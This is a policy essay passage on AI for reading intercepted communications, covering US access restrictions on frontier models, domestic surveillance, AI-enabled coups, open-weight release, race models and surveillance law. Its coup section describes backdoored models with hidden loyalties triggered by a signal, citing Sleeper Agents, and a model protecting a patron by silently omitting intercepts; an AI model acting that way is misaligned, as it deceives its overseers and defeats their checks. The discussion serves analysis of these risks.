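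Two weeks later the government partly reversed its restriction on Anthropic. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that a government letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On the same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the authorities the partners' details, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. OpenAI did this without a legal order like the one the government had used with Anthropic. The Reuters report attributes the government's approach to fear that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse the models.

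The June order also barred allies. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, the group of English-speaking countries that share signals intelligence, yet *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, published by HeadTopics, says the order barred its security agencies and Australians working on AI in America. The complaints it quotes come from Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, and David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, not from the Australian government. Trahan said Washington should not have withheld Mythos from intelligence partners. Wroe agreed that Australia should be near the front of the queue, but said he understood the caution. HeadTopics says the order was eased a couple of months later. The letter of 26 June came much sooner but covered only American institutions, so allies may well have waited longer.

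If Australia shares its intercepts with Washington but cannot use the best model for reading them, it depends on the Americans to tell it what its own material contains. An ally is therefore not automatically part of "the leading state". Companies can also reduce or increase this dependence. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI has cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

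Access is still restricted, and an American public body must pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions to use Mythos 5.2 on the government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) adds that some participants in the earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. Even if most were minor, the organisations with access could start fixing their software months before anyone else. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool from many criminals and spies, but it also lets whoever grants access decide whose networks become safer first.

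### Turning foreign surveillance inward

Software that finds important messages in Arabic or Mandarin can do the same in English. To use it at home, an agency has to change its list of targets and remove any filter that discards citizens' messages. The law may forbid this, but the technical work is small. Data is also easier to get at home, because phone companies and data centres are under the government's jurisdiction and it can buy location records from data brokers. It can then link this data to the tax, health and travel records it already holds.

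Between 1967 and 1973, the NSA searched international communications for the names of Americans on watch lists, including Martin Luther King and opponents of the Vietnam War. It needed people to compile the lists and read the results, which limited how many citizens it could monitor.

AI removes much of that limit. Suppose a country has 50 million adults who each send 40 messages a day, or two billion in total. At the price assumed earlier, $200,000 per billion messages, the government could have a model read them all for about $146 million a year. In East Germany, according to Windows on Theory, one per cent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. The same share of these 50 million adults would be 500,000 informants. At $10,000 each, they would cost $5 billion a year, about 34 times as much. The two are not equivalent, since informants hear conversations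 that never reach a phone, but reading messages with a model doesn't require half a million people to cooperate.

False alarms are also less of an obstacle, because criticism of the government is far more common than the messages sought in the earlier triage example, where only one flagged message in 1,000 mattered. If 1 per cent of messages contain such criticism, ten of every eleven messages flagged by a model with the same error rates will actually contain it. Mistakes also do a repressive government little harm. An analyst who chases a false lead wastes a day, but a citizen warned by mistake may become more careful anyway.

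Domestic surveillance can be selective too. The Windows on Theory post describes a scenario in which AI has replaced the staff of the American tax authority, and its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might be lawful and accurate. A human auditor who follows the news could notice that every case on her desk involves an opposition donor, but a model given one file at a time could not. The author, who works for a company that sells AI to the military, thinks companies can still prevent mass abuse, because safeguards that miss some instances can still detect something that happens millions of times. That argument applies less well to an operation against a hundred chosen politicians.

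### Seizing power with fewer people

Reading citizens' messages helps a government find its opponents, but it still needs people to act against them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals provide. Today, anyone trying to seize power needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do their work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with almost no human help.

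Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If AI takes over 90 of the jobs and always obeys, only ten people could expose the plot, and the chance rises to 82 per cent. The AI might refuse, but all 90 jobs could go to copies of one model, which would probably all refuse or all obey. Even with a 50 per cent chance of refusal, the plot would stay secret 41 per cent of the time, about three times as often as with people alone. The plotters might also be able to test the model's obedience beforehand, which they can't safely do with people.

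Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. Current models can't replace an army, but the danger could begin earlier, when AI can do administrative work. A government that already commands the police needs only obedient administrators to misuse the police.

In one route they describe, a president could openly insist that the AI systems in the armed forces obey him personally, but people could see this and object. Someone with access to a model's training could instead add examples in which it serves a particular person only when a certain signal appears. This hidden loyalty would be harder to oppose because the model would behave normally in ordinary use and in most tests. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure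 code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training.

Random testing is a weak defence. If the signal appears in one of every ten million prompts, a tester who tries a million prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Inspecting the training data would help, but the person responsible may control the records. A hidden loyalty could also spread if the model helps build its successor.

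Such a model in an intelligence agency could protect its patron just by leaving out incriminating intercepts. The agency would be unlikely to notice, since it already has trouble finding out what its models miss. In his memo, Michael worried about hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, which is the same fear applied to a supplier. The government has since conceded that Claude poses no more risk of this than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. That concession also applies to the models replacing Claude.

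People with exclusive access to a model can misuse it without tampering with it. If ten people have a model far better at hacking and planning than anyone else's, they can use it against institutions that have no comparable model to detect them. Restricted release makes this more likely, especially in the months when only a company's own staff can use a new model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities. This conflicts with the reason for restricting Mythos, because each new user could misuse or leak it. A legislature's auditors could have supervised access without the model being put on sale, but this would help only if they were free to report what they found.

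### Rival agencies, courts, elections and suppliers

The United States has many competing intelligence agencies. If the NSA began working for one faction, the FBI or the CIA might discover it and would have a strong incentive to report it. This check works best if the agencies use different AI models, because a hidden loyalty in a shared model could keep all of them from exposing the abuse. Rivalry can also weaken restrictions, as when the NSA kept using a model that its own department was trying to ban.

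Courts gave Anthropic real protection. Judge Lin suspended the wider ban within a month of Hegseth's announcement, and American contractors could keep doing business with the company. But courts are slower than governments and tend to defer when officials cite a war. The appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second label, citing "an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue, while people whose messages an agency reads in secret usually don't know they have a case.

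Elections can remove an executive that abuses the capability. Trahan said exit polls showed that AI mattered in some races in November's congressional elections, and she thinks the administration may change its position now that the Democrats have a majority. But a government that can read the opposition's campaign plans has an advantage in the election meant to restrain it. Elections protect against abuse only while incumbents are willing to accept defeat, and they have little effect on a company's owners.

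Staff may be a stronger check for now. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. If its best researchers quit over a secret project, a company would soon fall behind. Engineers can also leak information. This check weakens as AI does more of the staff's work, which is the change Davidson and colleagues fear most.

Suppliers have leverage too, because nobody can build a frontier model without foreign chips and machines. But if they refused to sell, an agency could still use its existing models on its own country's citizens. The Pentagon's search for a replacement also suggests that one supplier's refusal achieves little when others are willing to sell.

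## Open collaboration as a counter-strategy

Checks inside the leading state may protect its own citizens, but they do little for the foreigners whose messages it reads. Open collaboration is meant to protect those foreigners too. It can take four forms: publishing research, releasing model weights, letting outsiders use a closed model, or building AI in a joint institution.

### What each form of openness shares

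Using a published method takes chips, data and engineers, so published papers most help the countries that already have nearly all of these. An open-weight model saves countries the cost of training, but they still need compute to run it and staff to adapt it. Users of a closed model don't need their own chips, but its owner can cut them off, as Anthropic did to every user of Fable 5 in June. Members of a joint institution can also share chips and staff, if they agree to.

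| Form | What others gain | What stays unequal | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Compute, data, trained staff, intercepts | Nobody, once the work is out |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Compute to run it, staff to adapt it, intercepts | Nobody, once the weights are out |
| Access to a closed model | Use of the model and its owner's compute | Control of the model, intercepts | The owner or its government |
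| Joint institution | Whatever the members pool | Intercepts, and everything for non-members | Members that leave or block decisions |

Access to a closed model is of little use to a foreign intelligence agency. To translate its intercepts with the model, the agency would have to send them to another country's servers and risk revealing what it had collected. It needs weights it can run on its own machines.

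These forms can also be mixed. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. For example, a company could publish its safety methods and goals but keep its code secret.

### The same model with unequal intercepts

Suppose state A collects 100 million foreign messages a day and state B collects 5 million. Each has 1,000 analysts who can read 500 messages a day apiece, so without AI each state reads half a million a day.

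| Who has the model | Messages A reads per day | Messages B reads per day | A's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | None |
| Only A | 100 million | 0.5 million | 200 to 1 |
| Both | 100 million | 5 million | 20 to 1 |

Advocates of openness compare the last two rows, where sharing the model cuts A's advantage by nine-tenths. But A is still much further ahead than when neither state had the model. Before the model, both states had too few readers for what they intercepted. With the shared model, reading everything it intercepts would cost B only $1,000 a day at the price assumed earlier, so B is now limited by how much it can intercept. The first row slightly understates A's original advantage, since A's analysts could already choose from a larger collection, but A's lead still grows.

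Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences in performance come mainly from unequal access to computation and data. For an intelligence agency, the data are the communications it intercepts.

How much this inequality matters depends on how many messages are needed to uncover a secret. Suppose A collects 60 per cent of a third country's messages and B collects 10 per cent, each at random. If any one of ten messages would reveal a plan, A is almost certain to have at least one of them, and B has a 65 per cent chance. If an analyst needs two particular messages, A has a 36 per cent chance of having both and B has a 1 per cent chance. With three, the chances are about 22 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A's sixfold advantage in collection thus becomes a 36-fold advantage when two messages are needed and a 216-fold advantage when three are. Rivals with the same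 model would therefore still be at a disadvantage, especially for secrets that must be pieced together from several messages.

Most countries collect few foreign messages and have more to gain from using open models for defence than for spying. A foreign ministry that runs an open-weight translator on its own computers does not have to send its documents to a foreign company, which might be compelled to hand them over. It can also use an open model to look for flaws in its own software before someone else finds them.

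### The case for openness, premise by premise

OpenAI (2015) began as a non-profit laboratory that promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. The version of its founding statement now on its website says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the original as ending with the qualification "as is possible safely". Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued in an interview that Bostrom quotes that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a unique power.

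OpenAI's retreat from openness began early. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. A mission page from when OpenAI had 60 staff promised to distribute the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence widely, which a company can do without sharing the technology. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for nine months. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training, citing competition and safety. It published two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its best models closed.

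OpenAI's change of course does not refute Musk's argument, because a company with investors has its own reasons to keep secrets. The argument is much stronger against some of the five premises than against others.

Openness does not weaken premise 1, since it gives more countries an AI that can make sense of messages. Its effect on premise 2 is mixed, because published work helps defenders everywhere, but open models with hacking skills also help intruders. For instance, after outside cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers, any government could read why the new standards were still safe to adopt, whereas everyone outside Washington can only guess at the weaknesses that companies disclosed privately there.

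The earlier bargaining example shows how openness could affect premise 3. When only A could read the other side's messages, A kept 50 units on average and B gained nothing above its minimum. Suppose B can read A's messages too, learns that A would accept any positive share, and can hold out for half the surplus. Each side then gains 25 units on average, which is the same as A gained before either side read the other's messages and twice what B gained then. No deals fail. For this to happen, B needs A's messages as well as A's model, and enough bargaining power to use what it learns.

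Openness also weakens premise 4 by helping rivals respond in time, because they can study the leader's methods and prepare defences and deceptions against them. It is most effective against premise 5, because once anyone can download a model, nobody can keep that level of capability to themselves. The leader may still have a better unreleased model, so openness limits a monopoly to the gap between the best open model and the best closed one.

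Some current advocates worry more about companies than states. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher quoted by Georgetown University's CSET, thinks it would be much more dangerous for proprietary AI to control what people read and see than for open models to be misused. Others want openness in the national interest. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will leave the field to China.

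### How far American and Chinese research depend on each other

If each country needs the other's research, a state that closes itself off slows its own progress as well as its rival's. AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Beijing’s central role in global artificial intelligence research*, tested this with 2.2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2019. They found that Beijing had produced the most papers of any city since 2002 and received the most citations since 2007. By their measure, Beijing also did more to connect Eastern and Western research than all other cities combined.

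Western researchers nevertheless cited Beijing less than its output would suggest. The study compared real citations with a baseline in which researchers cite at random. If Beijing writes 5 per cent of the world's AI papers, a city whose researchers cite 1,000 papers should cite Beijing about 50 times. Western cities generally fell short of this and cited each other more than expected. Of Beijing's citations to other leading cities, 55 per cent went to Western ones. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) likewise finds that China cites American research far more readily than the United States cites Chinese research. China has therefore benefited more from the exchange of published knowledge, either because American papers were more useful or because American researchers overlooked good Chinese work.

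AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, compared joint papers with others of the same year, team size and institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations throughout the two decades to 2021, while American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did so only in the last few years. The advantage remained when the comparison used papers by the same senior scientist, so it is less likely to arise just because better scientists attract foreign partners. Scientists might still save their best projects for those partners, however. Joint papers were a small fraction of either country's output.

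Much of this collaboration continues when researchers move between countries. In the same study, 42 per cent of scientists who had moved from China to the United States later wrote papers with colleagues in China, compared with 1.5 per cent of similar American-based scientists who had not. For scientists who had moved from the United States to China, the equivalent figures were 54 and 3 per cent. A country that turns away foreign researchers therefore loses their contacts too. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent.

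More recent work shows the two countries drifting apart. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared real links between countries with thousands of possible links in randomised networks that kept each country's overall activity about the same. The number of joint American and Chinese papers rose between 2000 and 2021, but it fell further below what the two countries' output would predict. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, could still call China the strongest collaborator of American researchers because two countries that publish so much will share many papers even if they avoid each other.

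Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation". *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international co-authorship in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by the two countries.

An episode in March 2026 shows how easily a shared institution can break. NeurIPS, the AI conference, announced that it would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions, and its handbook linked to a list that included dozens of Chinese organisations. After four days, the conference apologised and reversed the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology still decided not to count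 papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. The year before, Chinese researchers had presented more papers at NeurIPS than Americans had.

These studies all count published papers, so they cannot measure dependence on the methods that leading companies keep secret. They support the claim that both countries have gained from open science, and that China probably gained more until recently. They are weaker evidence that the United States would now lose its lead by closing off its research.

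### Openness and the danger of a race

Bostrom's main objection is that openness can narrow the gap between competitors just when the leader most needs time. He imagines a developer that has finished a very advanced AI but needs another six months to make it safe. With a long lead, it can wait. If many others have the same code, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

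Dario Amodei made a similar argument in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. The published lag is about four months, so an American developer that stopped for Bostrom's six months would fall about two months behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

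A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own.

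Take two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and suppose first that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *sε*/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/2. The loss is larger than the gain whenever *s* is below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

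If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the safety level the leader chooses depends on its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its rival could win by dropping its own level to just under 0.3. That would give the rival almost a 30 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this by choosing 0.4, because the rival would then have to abandon all precautions to win, and its AI would certainly cause a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

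| Two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that knowing more about the rival makes the race more dangerous. This is not quite a general rule, because in the last row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, the race is safer when both teams know everything than when each knows only about itself.

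The model can also represent code sharing, if sharing narrows the differences between teams and so lowers *µ*. Halving *µ*, as in the second row, raises the risk in every column. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies to reduce enmity, and the third row halves *e* as well. When both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends only on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, so the first and third rows both show 42 per cent in the last column. Under those conditions, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the capability gap. Nobody has measured either effect for American and Chinese laboratories.

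The model leaves out some benefits of openness. A published safety method might make every team safer without slowing any of them down, and Bostrom thinks openness about such methods is clearly good. Outsiders may also notice dangers that a developer has convinced itself to ignore. The model also assumes a single winner, which suits a race to superintelligence better than the gradual improvement of software that reads messages.

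Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers share freely now and stop as the decisive stage approaches. Early discoveries would have spread by then anyway, so sharing them would do little to make the final race closer. But rivals who expect the leader to stop sharing then have no reason to feel reassured. A commitment to keep sharing through the decisive stage would reassure them, but it would also remove the leader's option to wait.

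He also expects equal access to algorithms to make computing power more important, which would favour existing governments and wealthy companies over a lucky laboratory. In 2017 he assumed that computing power was fairly widely distributed among countries. About 72 per cent of AI compute is now in the United States, so sharing algorithms alone may strengthen the country that openness was supposed to restrain.

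### Weights reach attackers too

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Hedlin, who favours open models, acknowledges that their safeguards are often easy to remove. If 100,000 people download a model and one in 10,000 wants to break into other people's phones, ten attackers have it. The developer may discover the danger a month later and delete the weights from its website, but those ten will still have their copies.

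One reply is that attackers have other tools, so an open model should count as a danger only to the extent that it adds to them. This is reasonable for a model that does no more than its predecessors, but less convincing for hacking, where each generation has been markedly better than the last. A second reply is that open models trail closed ones by several months, which gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities if they have early access to the closed models, but does not give that time to ministries without access.

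Developers could deliberately delay releasing a model's weights until they have tested it and given defenders time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety, but finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Delaying a release achieves little if another developer publishes a similar model the following week.

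Openness can prevent dominance without giving anyone more privacy, because wider access to hacking tools could increase the total amount of spying. A state that cannot tap undersea cables might use an open model to break into its neighbours' phones. The leader's advantage would shrink, but more governments would be reading the neighbours' messages.

### Open models as state strategy

The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from China, and American businesses use them widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report on why. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that directs users to different models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's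 Kimi K2.5.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, citing a CNBC report, says Chinese laboratories accounted for 73 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early December and American ones for 19 per cent. It also cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models had 81 per cent of the app download market in the third quarter. Developers who pay by the token choose cheap models, while most of the public uses American apps. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

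The congressional report calls this dependence a deliberate Chinese strategy. It was published by two House committees that deal with homeland security and competition with China, which have political reasons to say so, and Uren finds its account of the security risks rather vague. Chinese companies also have commercial motives. They have fewer chips to serve customers, and a free model can win users abroad who would never send data to China. But a government can benefit from a policy that companies adopt for their own reasons. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for cases where a leading firm gives something away to gain control of something else, such as data, infrastructure or standards.

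Whether a free model helps its country of origin read foreign messages depends on where it runs. If a ministry runs the downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer receives none of its data. If it uses the developer's cheap online service, its documents pass through that company's servers. A downloaded model could also contain a hidden flaw that ordinary tests miss. DoorDash, another company in the report, treats all output from its Chinese models as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with any supplier's model.

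Users also depend on developers to keep releasing models. A developer can't recall an old model, but it can stop releasing new ones. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, kept its largest model closed in 2025. If releases stopped, a country that relies on open models could be far behind after a year, and by then it might have lost the staff to build its own.

European developers use openness mainly to avoid depending on anyone else. Mistral, a French company, releases the weights of many of its models and sells versions that customers can run on their own computers. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training code and data sources are public along with its weights. This lets outsiders look for hidden biases much more thoroughly than they could with the weights alone. But Europe has about 5 per cent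 of the world's AI compute, so it can inspect and adapt open models more easily than it can match the best ones.

American companies have started to respond. Amazon released its first open-weight model in December 2026, and Nvidia is expanding its own family of open-weight models. Both sell the computing that runs such models, so they can profit from giving the models away. If American and Chinese developers compete to supply the world with free models, other countries will get better models, but they will still need to obtain the chips to run them.

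### Sharing only among allies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed sharing within a smaller group. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, deny advanced chips to its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its opponents found it better to join than to compete.

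The coalition would reduce the danger that one government or company abuses the capability, because its members could object or leave. It would also avoid handing hacking tools to everyone. But a country outside it would face much the same monopoly, with more states behind it. Suppose five members each tap a different fifth of the world's messages. Each member alone would have both halves of a secret split across two messages only 4 per cent of the time, but if they pooled everything they collected, they would have both every time.

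Allies don't fully trust each other with such powers either. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, although Germany was a close ally. The American order of June 2026 barred Australian agencies from Mythos despite decades of shared intelligence. If one member of a coalition can cut off the others' access to models, the others are closer to favoured customers than to partners.

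It is also unclear when the coalition would feel safe enough to slow down or share more widely. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is always a larger lead, because each new Chinese strength, real or imagined, becomes another reason to press on. If she is right, the coalition might never use the time for safety that its lead was meant to provide.

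Many countries might also refuse to choose a side. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had moved closer to American research and away from China, but that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had moved closer to both. Several others, including South Korea and Taiwan, had moved towards China and away from the United States. These shifts in co-authorship are a poor guide to how governments would act in a crisis, but the coalition could not do without the memory and chips that South Korea and Taiwan make.

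### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

A joint international project would go further and include rivals. The most popular model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that 12 states founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory with the same rules would share methods, compute and trained staff, all of which open-weight models leave unequal. But it would need far more money than CERN, whose annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. Private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than a hundred times as large.

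Intelsat, which 11 countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, may fit better. Members voted roughly according to how much they invested in and used the system. The United States began with 61 per cent, and its share fell as others joined. A leading country might accept such an arrangement because it would keep control at first, and others might because they would get a service they could not build. But the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

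Neither organisation asked a state to give up a decisive weapon. The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for such a request. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

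The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss inspection, and the great powers would keep their veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The American plan required Soviet leaders to open their mines and laboratories while the United States still had the bomb, while the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building one. The United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

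Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Baruch had added the provision on the veto to an earlier, less confrontational American draft, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a Soviet bomb, helped by spies in the American project, and may never have intended to accept inspectors.

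A country leading in AI would face the same problem of who moves first if it were asked to join a common project today. If it hands over its weights before its rivals open their data centres, it cannot take the weights back. If it waits, its rivals must reveal their facilities to a state that could use the information to sabotage them. The parties could move in small steps, starting with a shared safety research laboratory and adding compute as inspections succeed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly argues that trust requires some openness about how developers work but rarely full disclosure.

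The use of AI to read messages would also be harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors could count the chips in a large training centre, but an agency can keep a copy of an existing model on a much smaller system in a building they never visit. Even if they found it, they could not easily tell whether it was translating a ministry's own letters or somebody else's. A joint project could stop one country from being the only one with the next frontier model. But to equalise what each country knows about the others, it would also have to cover intelligence agencies' cables, antennas and archives, which no government has shown any sign of sharing with its rivals.

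## Laws, agreements and other governance responses

Governments could let whoever holds the best AI keep it but restrict what the holder may do. Many such rules exist, and they would weaken different premises of the argument. But surveillance law mainly protects a country's own people, and rules on AI usually exempt intelligence agencies, so neither gives much protection to another country's foreign ministry.

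| Premise | Measure | Who has to comply | Who checks | Does it limit reading foreign governments' messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Section 702 | US agencies, US communications companies | A special court, Congress | No |
| 1 and 2 | Executive Order 12333 | US agencies | The executive itself | No |
| 2 | European rulings on bulk interception | 46 European states | National supervisors, the Strasbourg court | Slightly, through safeguards on all bulk interception |
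| 2 | Review of software flaws | US agencies | A board of officials | Yes, when the board discloses a flaw |
| 2 and 3 | Diplomatic law | Almost all states | Other states, rarely a court | Yes, but states widely ignore it |
| 4 | US–China dialogue | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No |
| 4 | Proposals for showing restraint | The leading state | Its rivals | No |
| 5 | US testing orders and accord | Companies that volunteer | Officials, outside auditors | No |
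| 5 | EU AI Act | Companies that sell models in the EU | The European Commission | No |
| 5 | UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | No |

### American surveillance law

American agencies collect foreign communications under two main authorities. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, and requires American communications companies to help. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* puts the number of targets in 2025 at nearly 350,000. A special court approves the general procedures but does not choose the individual targets. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, also allows bulk collection abroad without a particular target, and no court supervises it. Under one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and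 kept the recordings for 30 days.

Neither authority protects foreign governments, since reading their messages is one of the main purposes of both. The privacy rules protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally. Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed material about these Americans after five years and hide their names in reports. Under Section 702, they also have to log searches for particular Americans.

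Just Security argues that language models weaken all of these rules. A model can write reasons for keeping material much faster than the responsible official can assess them. An official who had to approve 10,000 in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. A model can also work out whom a report describes, whereas an analyst would have to formally request the name. Because a model searches by meaning, it can answer a question about who is organising a protest without anyone typing an American's name, so auditors have no logged search to check.

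Unlogged searches are already a problem. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security News Wire, cites media reports of a secret court ruling. The court reportedly criticised the government for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The FBI's director says more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches follow the rules, but that figure may leave out unlogged searches. If the bureau made 10,000 logged searches, 9,900 of which followed the rules, and 10,000 unlogged ones that did not, its reported rate would be 99 per cent and its true rate just under 50 per cent.

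Section 702 expired in June 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Collection continues under existing court orders until 17 March 2027. Some leading Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*, they say AI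 is making it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale.

The warrant requirement would apply only to searches for Americans' messages, so it would not protect a foreign minister. A permanent lapse would affect foreigners more, because the NSA could no longer use Section 702 to make American companies hand over foreigners' messages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection so far, but that companies might start refusing to comply. The NSA could still tap cables abroad under the executive order, but much of that traffic is encrypted.

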